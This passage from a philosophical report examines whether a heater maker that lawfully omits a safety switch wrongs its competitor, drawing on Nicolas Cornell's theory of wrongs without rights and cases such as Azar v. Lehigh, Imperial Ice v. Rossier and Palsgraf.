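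Cornell also thinks that a right to fair contribution misdescribes the loss. If Birch's fault was failing to contribute, the natural remedy would be for it to give up what it gained, but Alder is complaining about what it lost. The two amounts can differ. Birch saved 60,000 on switches for the 10,000 heaters it sold to Alder's customers, while Alder lost 100,000. If Birch sells another 10,000 to people who would never have bought from Alder, the missing contribution rises to 120,000 and Alder's loss stays the same.

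This objection isn't decisive, because the harm from violating a right often differs from the value of what the right protects. A thief who takes a carpenter's saw may also make her lose a week's work, and she can reasonably complain about both. But it is clear what the thief took, because the carpenter owned the saw. For Alder, the equivalent of the saw would have to be Birch's share of the restraint. Alder's lost sales would then be a result of the wrong, not the wrong itself.

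### Signs of a shared practice

Whether Alder has a right to rule-keeping or fair contribution therefore depends on whether heater makers share a practice of restraint. In the original example they don't. Alder fits the switch by choice, and Hart gave the right only to people who had kept to restrictions "when required". Birch gains from Alder's choice, since Alder could more easily match a price of 45 if it weren't paying for switches. But Birch would gain in the same way if Alder paid for gold-plated switches, so that sort of gain can't be enough to give Alder the right.

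Even if all five companies fit switches, they may not have a practice in the relevant sense. Perhaps they all buy their thermostats from a supplier who builds the switch in, or customers won't buy a heater without one. In either case, a company that leaves the switch out is changing its product, not letting the others down. Better evidence of a practice would be that the companies kept fitting switches when they could have made more money without them.

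How heater makers react when one of them stops fitting the switch is also evidence of whether they share a practice of fitting it. Suppose the others accuse the company of not doing its part, and it replies that its supplier went bankrupt and that it will fit switches again by spring. Both sides are treating the switch as something heater makers owe one another. If the company instead tells the others to mind their own business, and they can't think of an answer, they probably have no such practice. A written standard with named members would be clearer evidence, though a trade can have a practice without one.

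The dispute between the news agencies shows what such evidence can look like in court. INS argued that the AP could not fairly complain, because it used INS's stories too. The AP answered that it used them only as tips, which it investigated for itself before selling any news, and that it was willing to let INS do the same. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hold this against the AP, because news agencies generally followed the practice and neither party called it unfair. The Court treated copying stories without checking them differently, but the AP denied doing that, and the trial court accepted its denial.

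The agencies' understanding about tips covered what rivals may do, whereas Alder needs an understanding about what rivals may not do. But the same kinds of evidence would help Alder: what the companies admit, what others in the trade do, and whether the complaining company accepts the standard for itself. Alder's case would be weak if the company had quietly left out the switch in a year when money was short.

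Alder must also show that Birch is connected with the practice. It could point out that Birch had fitted switches for years and criticised another maker for stopping, or that Birch put the common safety mark on its boxes. If Birch entered the trade last year and has never used the mark, Alder can point only to the good reputation of portable heaters, which Birch could not avoid sharing.

A final sign that the other makers hold a right is that they could give Birch permission to leave out the switches. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, Cornell's book *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart* (2025) counts the power to waive a duty among the marks of holding a right. Suppose Birch runs short of switches and asks the other four companies whether it may sell its last 2,000 heaters of the season without them. The other makers probably hold a right if this seems a sensible thing to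 ask and their agreement would settle the matter among the five. If the request seems absurd because they can't waive a protection meant for other people, Birch probably owes the switches to the people who will use the heaters, not to its rivals.

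## The view that a competitor can be wronged without having a right

If Birch owes the switch to the people who use its heaters, Alder could not have given Birch permission to leave it out. On many views, Alder would then have no complaint, because Birch never owed it anything. Cornell thinks a company can still have a complaint, because even if the duty is owed to the whole community, the company lost money when its rival breached the duty. *Competition Wrongs* defends this for losses in business, and Cornell's 2025 book defends a similar claim about wrongs in general.

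### Lehigh's customers

Cornell begins with what he calls the *standing claim*, that a company that loses business through a rival's misconduct has a personal grievance and not just a share in the public's. His first example is *Azar v. Lehigh Corp*, a 1978 case from the Florida District Court of Appeals. Lehigh, which was selling land in a large development, invited prospective buyers to visit, paid for their stay in the community's only motel, and had salespeople talk to them. Leroy Azar, who had once worked in Lehigh's sales department, followed these visitors to the motel. He offered to handle the cancellation of their contracts with Lehigh if they moved out of the motel and bought a plot from him at a lower price.

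Azar had a respectable defence. Federal law gave the buyers three days to cancel, so he wasn't asking anyone to break a contract, and he said they got comparable land for less. Another Florida court had recently remarked that an IBM salesman may ask a customer to give up its Xerox copier, as long as he doesn't suggest breaking a contract with Xerox. Azar relied strongly on that decision, according to Bailey and Colaluca (1979) in *Business, Professional and Other Torts*. But the court in his case found his conduct "unfair" by contemporary business standards and upheld a temporary order that kept him from approaching Lehigh's guests at the motel or the sales offices.

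Cornell thinks Azar also wronged Lehigh morally. Azar was taking its customers "and not in an honorable way", so Lehigh could reasonably resent him. Another guest who watched Azar knocking on motel doors might have disapproved, but would have had no reason to resent him.

Someone could object that courts let competitors sue only because competitors make good enforcers. Cornell replies by contrasting their lawsuits with those brought on the public's behalf. American law allows private individuals to sue people who defraud the federal government. The damages depend on what the government lost, the individual receives a share, and the government can take over the case. A company that sues a competitor, however, runs its own case and claims for its own losses. This shows that the law treats the company as if it were a victim. It is weaker evidence that the company is one, since a legislature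 that only wanted to motivate enforcers might also let them recover their losses. The reaction to Azar is better evidence, because people can have it without knowing any law.

Cornell's *independence claim* is that no right which the injured company held beforehand explains its grievance.

Azar's case is an imperfect example of this. Lehigh owned the motel and had paid for the visits, and the order protected only customers Lehigh had brought there. A defender of rights could therefore say that Azar wronged Lehigh by using its efforts for his own ends. Cornell answers that interfering with a contract need not involve using anyone else's efforts. For example, someone may persuade a landlord to break a lease simply because they want the premises.

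He also points out that Lehigh would have had no legal claim against a concerned consumer advocate who talked the same buyers out of the same contracts. If Lehigh had a right against such interference, the advocate would have violated it too. Rights can have exceptions. Firefighters may break down a door to reach a fire, but the owner's right to the door still matters, and it is natural to think someone should pay to replace it. Nobody thinks the advocate should pay Lehigh for its lost sales. This suggests Lehigh's complaint depends more on Azar's reasons for interfering than on a right to keep its buyers.

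### Boxers and mousetraps

Cornell's explanation starts from the opposite assumption to Dworkin's. For Dworkin, the winner has nothing to justify until the loser shows that somebody violated its rights. Cornell asks us to suppose that people generally do have to justify the losses they cause. Competition then provides a justification, but only because it does some good.

Cornell takes the idea from Thomas Nagel, who argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that reason may require people to consider what matters to others. Boxing looks like an exception, since each fighter tries to win without any concern for his opponent. In a passage that Cornell quotes, Nagel explains that there are good reasons for holding the match, and that the fighters would undermine those reasons by helping each other: "One cannot win a victory over a complaisant opponent." So the boxers may concentrate on winning,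 within limits set by the foul rules, the heavy gloves and a doctor who can stop the fight.

Cornell argues that business competitors have a similar licence. Nobody would build a better mousetrap if they had to worry about putting other mousetrap makers out of business, so everyone benefits from this licence. But it covers only conduct that fits the reasons for having competition. Cornell cites the philosopher Christopher McMahon, who says that companies could often avoid harming others without losing efficiency. In those situations, they have no economic excuse for the harm.

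A company therefore wrongs another, on this account, if two things are true:

- It causes the other company a loss.
- It does so through conduct that is inconsistent with the social value of the competition.

Cornell sums this up as "individual harm paired with socially unjustifiable conduct", and both parts are required. If Birch had undercut Alder by finding a cheaper factory, Alder would still have lost the sales, but Birch could have justified its conduct. Even if Birch could not justify leaving out the switch, the kettle maker in the next street would have no complaint, because it lost nothing.

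Because the wrong depends on a loss, the account avoids the difficulties Cornell finds in a right that competitors keep the rules or contribute fairly. A blunder by Birch that helps Alder doesn't wrong Alder. Static Control can have a complaint even if Lexmark has no matching one, and Alder's complaint is about its own loss rather than Birch's savings.

Birch would have to explain why Alder should bear the loss. Usually "we charged less and people preferred it" is a complete answer, but it may not be if Birch could charge less only because it left out something that protects people.

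Cornell assumes, rather than proves, that people generally have to answer for the losses they cause, and he relies on examples to make the assumption attractive. One is a hotel owner who closes the hotel out of spite and ruins the restaurant next door. Another, which he expects some readers to resist, is a shopper who buys the last carton of milk just to pour it down the drain.

Some examples are harder for Cornell. A regular customer who gets bored with a café and stops going costs it money, but she doesn't owe it an explanation. Cornell agrees that nobody wrongs a seller by declining to buy, and he could say that customers have a licence too, because markets work only if they choose freely. But people also cause each other losses outside markets. A man who moves to another city may leave his friends lonelier, and he doesn't seem to need a licence to move. If almost every loss needs an excuse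 and almost everybody has one, Dworkin's lanes look like a simpler way to reach the same verdicts. The two approaches reach different verdicts on spite, waste and misconduct, where Cornell's seem at least as natural as Dworkin's.

### Selling ice in Santa Monica

Cornell finds his reversed burden of justification in the law on inducing people to break contracts. S. L. Coker had sold an ice distribution business in and around Santa Monica and promised not to sell ice there again. The Imperial Ice Company later acquired the business and the right to enforce his promise. When Coker started selling ice there, Imperial sued him and his suppliers, Rossier and two others. It alleged that the suppliers had persuaded him to break his promise so they could sell him ice at a profit.

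In *Imperial Ice Co. v. Rossier*, Justice Traynor (1941) of the Supreme Court of California said that a company can sue someone who uses fraud or threats to induce a breach of contract. In most American states, it could also sue over lawful pressure, unless there was "sufficient justification". A person is justified if they are protecting an interest with greater social value than the stability of contracts. For example, they may induce someone to break a contract that would endanger health or safety, and a union may use peaceful tactics to improve working conditions. Whether the person acted out of ill will doesn't matter in itself.

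Traynor then reasoned that free competition is important enough to justify luring away a rival's customer who has no contract with the rival. But a company may not actively induce a breach of contract just to gain an advantage over the rival. The suppliers would not have been liable if they had merely sold ice to Coker, but Imperial alleged that they had done more, so the court let its claim go ahead.

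Cornell takes this to show that the wrong depends on how the conduct affects society, not on whether another rule already prohibited it. The case fits his theory well, but not perfectly. Traynor observed that the contract gave Imperial a right to sell ice free from Coker's competition. Imperial held that right against Coker and not against Rossier, who had promised nothing. A defender of rights would still say that it explains why Imperial had grounds for complaint.

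Traynor said that protecting people's safety can excuse an otherwise wrongful interference with a company's business. Alder would also have to argue, as Traynor did not, that neglecting people's safety can remove an excuse that a company would otherwise have.

### Rubble in the road

*Public nuisance* is the closest legal model for a breach of a public duty that wrongs one party in particular. It is conduct that interferes with the interests of the community at large. Most people it affects can't sue for damages, because a person must have suffered a different kind of harm from other members of the public to do so.

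Suppose a builder dumps rubble across a public road. A hundred drivers each lose ten minutes to a detour, and a garage that customers can reach only by that road loses a week's takings. On this model, the garage has a claim and the drivers don't. Yet the garage doesn't own the road or its customers, and its permission would not have made the rubble acceptable. The builder's duty was to the public, and the garage has a special complaint because of what the breach cost it.

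Alder could describe itself in the same way. If Birch had a duty to the public to fit the switch, the public suffers a greater danger of fire, while Alder suffers a different kind of harm, a loss of 100,000 in profit. Cornell doesn't mind if people call the basis of such a complaint a "public right", as long as they don't think the right belongs to the company.

Cornell thinks competition law is full of cases like public nuisance, which lawyers have tended to regard as an anomaly. The comparison shows that a private complaint can arise from a public duty. But everyone already agrees that builders may not block roads, and Alder would first have to show that Birch had a duty to fit a switch that the law didn't require.

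### Conduct that breaks no rule

In most of Cornell's business examples, such as a ride-hailing company accused of breaking labour law, the law shows what the public norm is. When a company lawfully lowers its safety standards, one has to find the norm elsewhere.

Cornell says that interference "can be tortious without being otherwise unlawful", and Azar is an example. (A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can sue.) This helps Alder only a little, because Azar's conduct was still unlawful as a tort, even if no other law forbade it. But Birch's conduct is lawful in every respect. At most, Azar shows that a public norm need not be written down in advance.

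Traynor's opinion also contains a passage that favours Birch. He said that a company is free to cut prices, advertise and seek customers "in the usual lawful manner", even if this leads someone to break a contract with a competitor. Birch cut its price and sold to people who had no contract with Alder.

Cornell goes further in his remarks about sport. He imagines swimmers who lose to rivals in more buoyant swimsuits that break no existing rule. He thinks it natural to see the losers as wronged if the suits are at odds with the values of the sport. He is more cautious about tactics such as time-wasting and grunting in tennis. He considers a complaint about these "at least intelligible", but thinks whether it is justified depends on whether the tactic is wrongful or "merely crafty".

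Cornell also gives examples from ordinary life. In one, a worker misses out on a promotion because a colleague is willing to help the manager cover up their unit's poor productivity. The colleague may have broken no law, but Cornell thinks the worker's resentment can be appropriate.

So Cornell doesn't think that only illegal conduct can wrong a competitor. But the swimsuits are an easier case than the heaters in one respect, because a swimming race exists to find out who swims best, and a suit that makes the swimmer faster defeats that purpose. A market for heaters has several purposes, and Birch's cheaper heater serves at least one of them. The heaters are the easier case in another respect, because a heater without a switch can burn someone's home down, while the swimsuits only spoil a race.

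Cornell doesn't discuss companies that meet every safety requirement but spend less on safety than their rivals. Applying his theory to them is an inference, and it needs these premises:

1. Birch has to be able to justify causing Alder's loss, even though Alder had no right to the sales.
2. The value of competition justifies such a loss only if the conduct that caused it is consistent with that value.
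3. Leaving out a protection can be inconsistent with the value of competition even when the law allows it.
4. Leaving out this switch was inconsistent with it.
5. Alder lost its sales because of the missing switch, and not just because Birch was selling heaters too.
6. Birch has no other justification.

Cornell argues for the claims about justifying losses, and his swimsuit example supports the idea that lawful conduct can conflict with a competition's value. The rest of the argument depends on facts about heaters and the people who buy them. If the switch prevents hardly any fires, Birch probably didn't need to fit it. If the buyers chose Birch's heater for its colour, Alder didn't lose those sales because of the missing switch.

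Birch's most likely alternative justification is that it relied on the law, since a heater maker needs to know in advance what it may sell and safety regulations are the obvious place to look. Alder could answer that manufacturers often know about dangers before the law addresses them. If Birch's engineers have watched their heater tip over and scorch a carpet, they can infer from the lack of a regulation only that nobody will fine them.

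The reason there is no regulation matters because, on Cornell's account, Birch's duty is to the public. If the legislature considered requiring the switch and decided against it because some tenants could not then have afforded a heater, that decision looks much like the public releasing Birch from its duty. If the legislature never considered heaters, the public has not released Birch.

### The dry cleaner

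Suppose that Alder dismisses forty workers after losing its 10,000 sales, and that the dismissals cost a dry cleaner near its factory 3,000 in trade. If Birch had no justification for leaving out the switch, its unjustified conduct has caused the dry cleaner a loss too. Cornell considers a similar dry cleaner, who serves the employees of a wronged company, and recognises that letting her sue sounds absurd.

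Lawyers usually exclude such claims by requiring *proximate cause*, roughly a close enough connection between the wrong and the harm. Cornell thinks this requirement generally limits liability by reference to a right, so his theory can't easily use it. He would instead limit complaints by what the conduct actually caused, or by what is practical to administer.

Neither limit quite works. Birch's conduct did cause the dry cleaner's loss. Courts may be too busy to hear every case like hers, which gives her a reason not to sue, but that isn't evidence that Birch didn't wrong her. Cornell also can't say that companies can wrong only their competitors, because he thinks they can wrong suppliers such as Static Control.

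A defender of Cornell could accept that the dry cleaner has a complaint and argue that this is less strange than it sounds. If an arsonist burned down Alder's factory, the dry cleaner might well feel that he owed her an apology, though he damaged nothing of hers. Perhaps her complaint about Birch seems odd mainly because it is small and hard to prove. But the seriousness of arson may distort our reactions. If a careless lorry driver hit a power line and closed the factory for a week, it would be much less natural for the dry cleaner to expect an apology.

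One could also narrow the theory so that a company wrongs others only when it gains what they lose. This would exclude the dry cleaner, because Birch gained the 10,000 sales that Alder lost but gained nothing from her. Cornell would probably not accept this change, since he thinks a company can wrong a rival even by confusing customers so badly that they buy nothing from either. Under the narrower theory, if a Birch heater started a fire and put people off portable heaters altogether, Alder also could no longer object to the sales it lost as a result, because Birch didn't gain them.

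### Rivals as judges

Cornell's theory also seems to invite companies to judge one another's value to society. A serious newspaper that lost readers to a gossip magazine could complain that the magazine was bad for the public, and a baker of plain bread who lost customers to a doughnut shop could say the same about the shop. The comparison of companies to boxers was meant to show that competitors shouldn't have to worry about one another, but they would have to if every loser could demand a justification.

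Cornell replies that a company doesn't have to assess the social value of every choice it makes, just as a boxer doesn't have to consider the force of each punch. Companies have "limited prerogatives" to pursue their own aims. Having a complaint is also different from deciding whether it is justified, so Alder may sincerely believe that Birch wronged it and be mistaken. In Azar's case, the court judged his conduct by the standards of business in general rather than by Lehigh's opinion of him.

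But even impartial judges can find such questions difficult. When Apple was preparing to launch the iPad, Amazon's Kindle had 90% of the e-book market, and Amazon was selling popular titles for $9.99, close to or below what it paid for them. Apple offered publishers contracts that let them set their own prices but required them to match any lower price elsewhere. The matching requirement gave publishers a strong reason to stop Amazon from charging $9.99. Five of the six largest publishers signed, and Amazon had to accept new terms. According to the US Department of Justice's experts, average e-book prices rose by 23.9% in the following year.

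In 2015, a US appeals court ruled two to one to uphold a finding that Apple had broken antitrust law. The dissenting judge thought that Apple had arguably helped competition by breaking Amazon's hold on the market. For Cornell, whether Apple wronged Amazon depends on whether the dissent was right about competition. Judges who had studied the case in detail disagreed, so a heater designer can hardly be sure of the answer in advance.

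Rights can be hard to identify too, as the Supreme Court justices showed when they disagreed about copied news. But uncertainty is a greater problem for Cornell's theory when the conduct is lawful. Boxers know the rules on gloves and fouls before the match, and a company can read the law to learn what it requires, but Birch would have to work out for itself what the value of competition required.

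The most promising reply is that a company loses its licence only when its conduct clearly conflicts with the public's interests. Birch would then not have wronged Alder if reasonable people could disagree about the switch. Alder would have fewer valid complaints, but the theory would no longer require every company to defend its products to every disappointed rival.

### Public duties and private complaints

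The switch is meant to protect users and their neighbours, not heater makers, so it may seem wrong for Alder to demand 100,000 because of a danger to other people. A family whose flat had burned down might be disgusted to learn that Alder had asked Birch for money first.

But Alder's complaint wouldn't replace the family's. If a cyclist hits the rubble in the road and breaks her arm, and the garage loses a week's trade, the builder should be accountable to both, since paying the garage doesn't compensate the cyclist. Likewise, Alder wouldn't be seeking compensation for fires. It would mention the danger only to show that Birch can't use the defence a competitor usually has.

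Cornell welcomes the view's wider implications, suggesting that breaches of many public regulations, perhaps even environmental ones, could give rise to private grievances. He also says it would be "perversely antagonistic" to think of ourselves as always having rights against our rivals. But the same criticism might apply to thinking of ourselves as always having potential grievances against them.

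If Alder had a right to the switch, though, it could insist on one while Birch was still designing its heater. On Cornell's account, Alder has no say in the design, and Birch only has to do what it already ought to do for the public's sake. Someone who already thinks Birch should have fitted the switch can therefore accept Cornell's account without requiring anything more of Birch's heaters. The account only adds Alder to the people Birch must answer to for leaving the switch out.

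## Whether every wrong is the violation of a right

On Cornell's account, Birch may have wronged Alder even though Alder had no right that Birch fit the switch. Many philosophers and lawyers think this is impossible, because they hold that wronging someone always means violating their rights. Molina (2026), in *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart, by Nicolas Cornell*, a review in *Mind*, calls this the "wrongs-entail-rights" thesis. Cornell attributes it to the judges Holmes and Cardozo and to several contemporary philosophers, including Ripstein and R. Jay Wallace. If they are right, Alder either had a claim-right that Birch fit the switch or has no complaint.

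### The scales on the platform

Arguments about the thesis often refer to an accident at a New York railway station. Helen Palsgraf was waiting for a train to Rockaway Beach when a man carrying a small parcel jumped aboard another train that was moving. He seemed about to fall, so one guard reached out to help him in and another pushed him from behind. The parcel fell onto the rails. It looked like a bundle of newspaper but contained fireworks, which exploded and knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform. The scales hit Palsgraf, and she sued the railway.

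Cardozo (1928), in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, ruled against Palsgraf. The guards may have been careless with the passenger's parcel, but nothing about it suggested a danger to someone standing so far away, so they had no duty to her to handle it differently. Cardozo said that she had to show "a violation of her own right" and could not rely on a breach of duty to the passenger.

Judge Andrews dissented. He thought that everyone has a duty to the world at large not to threaten other people's safety unreasonably, and that a person who breaches it wrongs whoever gets hurt, however unexpectedly. He said that Palsgraf was suing for a breach of duty "to herself", since a duty to everyone included her. Cornell also thinks that the guards wronged her, but he agrees with Cardozo that she had no right, as Scott Hershovitz explains in a 2017 review for Jotwell.

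Cardozo's main reason for denying Palsgraf a right doesn't apply to Alder. The guards could not have foreseen her injury, whereas Birch could easily foresee that a cheaper heater would take sales from other heater makers. But Cardozo also pointed out that the guards had endangered a parcel at most, while Palsgraf was claiming for an injury to her body. He thought this mismatch showed that it was futile to base her right on a wrong to the passenger. Alder has the same problem in reverse, because the missing switch endangers people's bodies and homes, while Alder is complaining about lost profit.

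### What connects the two parties

The main argument for the thesis is that a wrong act can harm many people while wronging only some of them, and something has to explain why it wrongs those people and not the others. Defenders of the thesis think the explanation must be a connection that existed before the act, and that a claim-right is the obvious candidate.

Hershovitz imagines a therapist who improperly tells a patient that the previous patient's father abused her. The second patient dwells on the remark and later falsely accuses her own father. While driving carefully to see his lawyer, her father hits and kills a child who has run into the road. The therapist's wrongdoing led to the child's death, but Hershovitz thinks it would be unfair for the child's parents to blame the therapist, who had no reason to guard against such an accident. If the therapist wronged only the people whose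 rights he violated, then only the previous patient can complain. Cornell needs some other limit on who can complain, and he had the same difficulty with the dry cleaner near Alder's factory.

The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer defends the thesis for law in *Hohfeld and Some Missed Opportunities*, holding that nobody is entitled to a legal remedy unless someone has contravened a legal claim-right of theirs. He says that the tort theorists John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky strongly support the same principle, but he disagrees with them about duties to the public. In 1968 the California Supreme Court held that occupiers of land must take care for the safety of anyone who enters. Goldberg and Zipursky thought the court had stopped basing liability on rights. Kramer replies that an occupier owes the duty separately to each person, so each has a claim-right.

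Kramer's reply challenges Cornell, who treats Birch's duty to fit the switch as a public one. Perhaps Birch owes the switch to each member of the public, including everyone who works at Alder, but presumably it owes it to them as protection from fire. Alder's directors would then have a right not to be burned by a Birch heater, but that right would not cover the 100,000.

Wallace's view is more favourable to Alder. In the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), he says he sees morality as linking us to anyone our actions might affect, even people we have never met or promised anything. For example, you owe it to strangers on the pavement not to block their way. On this view, Alder doesn't need a past agreement with Birch to have a claim against it. But Alder must still show that its possible loss gave it a good enough objection to what Birch was planning, and a foreseeable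 loss isn't always enough, as the example of the customer who gets bored with a café shows.

### The overheard lie

Cornell's book argues that wrongs and rights have different roles, and that we can recognise a right by what comes with it. In a December 2025 review for Jotwell, the legal philosopher Sandy Steel lists Cornell's five marks of a right:

1. The holder has the power to waive the other party's duty.
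2. The holder can demand that the other party do its duty.
3. The duty is enforceable.
4. The other party has a special kind of reason to do its duty, which overrides or excludes ordinary considerations.
5. Holding the right involves a distinctive experience.

A right need not have all five marks, and no single mark proves that a right exists. But if someone has a complaint and all five marks are missing, Cornell concludes that they were wronged without having their rights violated.

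In one of Cornell's examples, you overhear a colleague tell a customer that the South Bridge has reopened. You later have an asthma attack, set out for the hospital by that route, and find the bridge closed. Your colleague then admits he lied because he disliked the customer. Cornell thinks you can resent this and expect an apology. But your colleague lied to the customer, not to you, so your right would have to be something like a right not to be harmed by relying on a lie told to someone else. Everyone who might have overheard would need the same right, yet they could not all control what he said, and he could hardly consider each of them before speaking.

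Steel suggests changing the example so that your colleague had been careless about the bridge instead of lying. He finds it less clear that you would then have a complaint. If the lie makes the difference, perhaps everyone has a right not to suffer serious distress because of a lie, whether or not the liar could foresee the distress.

Jonker (2023) proposes in *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity* that a single right belongs to whoever might foreseeably rely on the lie. Before a race, we can say that the first person across the line has a right to the trophy, even if we don't know who that will be. Similarly, your colleague need only think about someone in your position, not everyone in the office.

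Another reply is that a large number of rights need not burden the people who must respect them. Slavny (2025), in *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims*, imagines a button that kills a random person somewhere in the world. Perhaps everyone alive has a right that you not press it. If so, you can respect billions of rights as easily as one, by not pressing the button.

Wallace also thinks that the details that make someone a victim in such cases usually give that person a right. Jonker reports that Wallace allows that there may be exceptions, in which a person has only a "secondary claim" not to be harmed by the violation of someone else's right. Wallace distinguishes these claims from rights because nobody can tell beforehand who will have such a claim or what that person could demand.

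None of this uncertainty applies to Alder. Birch's sales staff could probably have named Alder as the company that would lose most from a cheaper heater, and Alder would have known exactly what to ask for. So if Birch wronged Alder, Cornell can't explain Alder's lack of a right by saying that nobody could have foreseen its loss. He has to rely on the other differences between having a right and having a complaint.

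### The roofer's guarantee

Another of Cornell's examples doesn't depend on an unexpected victim. A roofer finishes replacing your roof and promises that it will last at least twenty years. It fails the next winter. He has to replace it and cover your losses, but Cornell thinks the roofer also owes you an apology because he didn't keep his word. If he had promised only to pay for any failure, he could have given the guarantee in good conscience even if he knew the roof wouldn't last.

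Yet it is hard to say what the roofer had a duty to do. He had already finished the work when he promised that the roof would last, and he didn't promise to do anything more to it. Cornell argues that if rights have to give other people reasons for action, you had no right that the roof last, even though its failure wronged you.

Steel regards guarantees as the hardest of Cornell's examples for defenders of the thesis. He replies that when a roof fails within a year, we suspect poor work or a careless assurance. In his own version, the work is excellent and roofs of this kind have not failed in twenty years of research. You tell the roofer that you don't believe the roof will last but are happy to accept his promise. Ten years later it fails because of an undetectable weakness in one piece of timber. Steel thinks the roofer should regret this, and perhaps tell you so, but that resentment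 would be out of place.

Alder's complaint needs the same treatment. If Birch's boxes showed a picture of a switch, Alder's owners might resent the deception more than the missing part. So we should suppose the boxes say "no cut-off switch" in large letters and buyers choose the heater anyway because it costs 5 less. Alder still loses the sales and the family upstairs is still at risk, but some people who sympathised with Alder will probably change their minds.

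### Whether the dispute is about words

A defender of the thesis can always answer Cornell by naming a right not to be wronged in that way. The dispute may therefore seem verbal, with one side using "right" for any basis for a complaint and the other reserving the word for something more specific.

Some versions of the dispute are probably verbal. Fornaroli (2024), in *Rights, Wronging, and Equality of Status*, distinguishes two senses of "wronging". In the first, it means violating a right. In the second, A wrongs B if B can fittingly resent what A did and A is in moral debt to B. The thesis is true by definition in the first sense, but then it doesn't settle whether Birch owes Alder an apology. In the second sense, it is a substantial claim that someone could deny without misusing a word.

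The disagreement is real if the two sides would let Alder do different things. Suppose that Alder hears about Birch's design six months before the heater goes on sale. If Alder had a right to the switch, it could insist that Birch include one, waive the duty or charge for the waiver, whereas without the right it could only complain afterwards. A defender who says that Alder had a "right", but gives it none of these powers during those six months, disagrees with Cornell only about the word "right".

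Jonker's proposal is harder to classify. He leaves open whether an unidentified right-holder can exercise powers such as waiver. This hardly matters in the case of the overheard lie, because nobody knows to ask for a waiver. But Alder can ask Birch for the switch, so anyone who says that Alder has a right must decide whether Birch has to listen.

### The five marks applied to Alder

The power to sell a waiver would have strange results. Suppose Birch pays Alder 3 per heater for permission to leave out the switch. On 10,000 heaters, Alder gets 30,000, Birch keeps the other 30,000 it saves, and the family upstairs is in as much danger as before. A defender can say that Alder has released Birch only from its duty to Alder, and that Birch still owes the switch to the people at risk. But then Alder has sold little more than a promise not to complain, which it could also sell on Cornell's account.

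Alder can write to Birch during the six months to demand the switch, but so can the kettle maker. Birch would probably owe Alder in particular an answer if the five heater makers shared a practice of fitting switches. But in the original example, Birch could reply that its designs are its own business and that it will discuss safety with the people who use its heaters. Alder might still warn Birch that it will complain if it loses sales, and Birch may take the warning seriously, but a warning isn't a demand for something Birch owes.

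Enforcement gives a less clear result. Steel thinks that if Palsgraf had seen the scales falling and been able to push them towards the guards, she could permissibly have done so, which is some evidence that she had a right after all. Alder may not block the road from Birch's warehouse to protect its sales. This does not show that Alder has no right, because an employee may not take unpaid wages from the till either, though she certainly has a right to them. If Alder could permissibly do something that the kettle maker could not to make Birch fit the switch, that would be stronger evidence of a right, but it is hard to think of an example.

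On the special kind of reason, Cornell gives a fireworks example, which Jonker also discusses. Someone sets up a display in a park, forgets the warning signal, and has time to save only one of two children. The boy has loving parents and the girl has nobody. Cornell thinks that letting the boy die would wrong his parents too, but that their grief should not tip the choice towards saving him. He infers that the parents have no right to have the person save him.

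Slavny disagrees. He imagines that a runaway trolley will kill one of two people, and that five bystanders will suffer lifelong trauma if they see a particular one of the two die. He thinks a rescuer who can save only one should, other things being equal, save the person whose death would traumatize the bystanders.

Birch could face a similar choice. Suppose it carelessly orders too few switches and can fit them to only one of two models, which are equally dangerous without them. One model competes with Alder's heater and the other has no competitors. Slavny's argument suggests that Birch has some reason to put the switches in the model that would otherwise take sales from Alder. But this looks like an ordinary reason, since if the other model were slightly easier to assemble with a switch, few people would think Birch had to accept the inconvenience for Alder's sake.

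The experience of having a right is the hardest mark to check. If a supplier tells Alder that it won't deliver the thermostats it has sold, Alder's directors will feel let down before they have lost anything. News of Birch's design is more likely to alarm them first and make them resentful later, if sales fall. But some directors think of buyers as "our customers" and would feel robbed by any competitor, so their feelings are weak evidence either way.

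In the original example, Alder seems to lack most of the marks. Cornell can conclude that if Birch wronged Alder, it did so without violating a right. But Cardozo could accept the same findings and conclude that Birch did not wrong Alder at all, because the marks that help to show whether Alder had a right don't show whether it needed one to be wronged.

### What would settle it

Tort law is unlikely to decide between them. *What Is a Tort?* (Ramakrishnan 2026) contrasts the view that torts are wrongs between particular parties with the view that they are rules about moral liability to provide a remedy. On the second view, a court could make Birch pay Alder without implying that Birch had wronged it.

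A better test would be a case with a foreseeable victim and no lie or broken promise, where people still think, after reflection, that the victim is owed an apology despite having had no say beforehand. Azar's pursuit of Lehigh's customers comes close, but Lehigh owned the motel and had paid for their visits. Alder's case has fewer such complications, but people disagree about whether Alder has a complaint.

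It would also help to have a principle, not based on rights, that correctly limits who has a complaint. Slavny imagines that Ali sets off an explosion in a quarry without putting up a fence to protect hikers. The hikers escape, but an unforeseeable storm blows in a paraglider from miles away, and the explosion injures her. Slavny thinks that Ali wrongs her, although he was at fault only towards the hikers. It would be odd for Ali to feel only the regret of someone who had caused an accident through no fault of their own.

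Slavny considers a broad and a narrow explanation. On the broad one, Ali wrongs anyone whom his wrongful act harms, unless the harm comes about in too roundabout a way. On the narrow one, the harm must also be similar to whatever made the act wrong. The paraglider has a complaint either way, because the explosion injured her as it might have injured a hiker. But if leaving out the switch was wrong because of the danger of fire, the narrow explanation probably excludes Alder, whose loss has nothing to do with burns or smoke. It would also exclude the dry cleaner. Anyone who wants to include Alder but not the dry cleaner needs a different principle, perhaps one based on Cornell's view that competitors have a special licence to harm one another.

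Philosophers can often leave the dispute open. In an article on self-defence, *In defense of no one*, Bowen (2025) writes about wronging people and deliberately takes no position on whether this always violates their rights. Birch's engineers can also leave it open, since the case for fitting the switch rests on the danger to users.

Alder's owners can't avoid the dispute so easily, because whether Birch owes them an apology may depend on how it is resolved. But the dispute matters less the more commitments the two companies have made to each other. For example, Cornell and Cardozo could agree that Birch wronged Alder if it broke a promise to Alder to fit the switch.

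## When lowering safety within the law is unjustified

If Birch has promised Alder nothing, Alder's complaint depends on Birch having done something it shouldn't have. So far this report has mostly assumed that it did. Birch obeyed the law and people were happy to pay its price, so anyone who thinks it should still have fitted the switch has to explain why. The philosophers Christopher McMahon and Joseph Heath look for the reason in the purpose of markets. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known opposing argument, that a company does enough if it obeys the law and deals honestly.

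### Transfers and external costs

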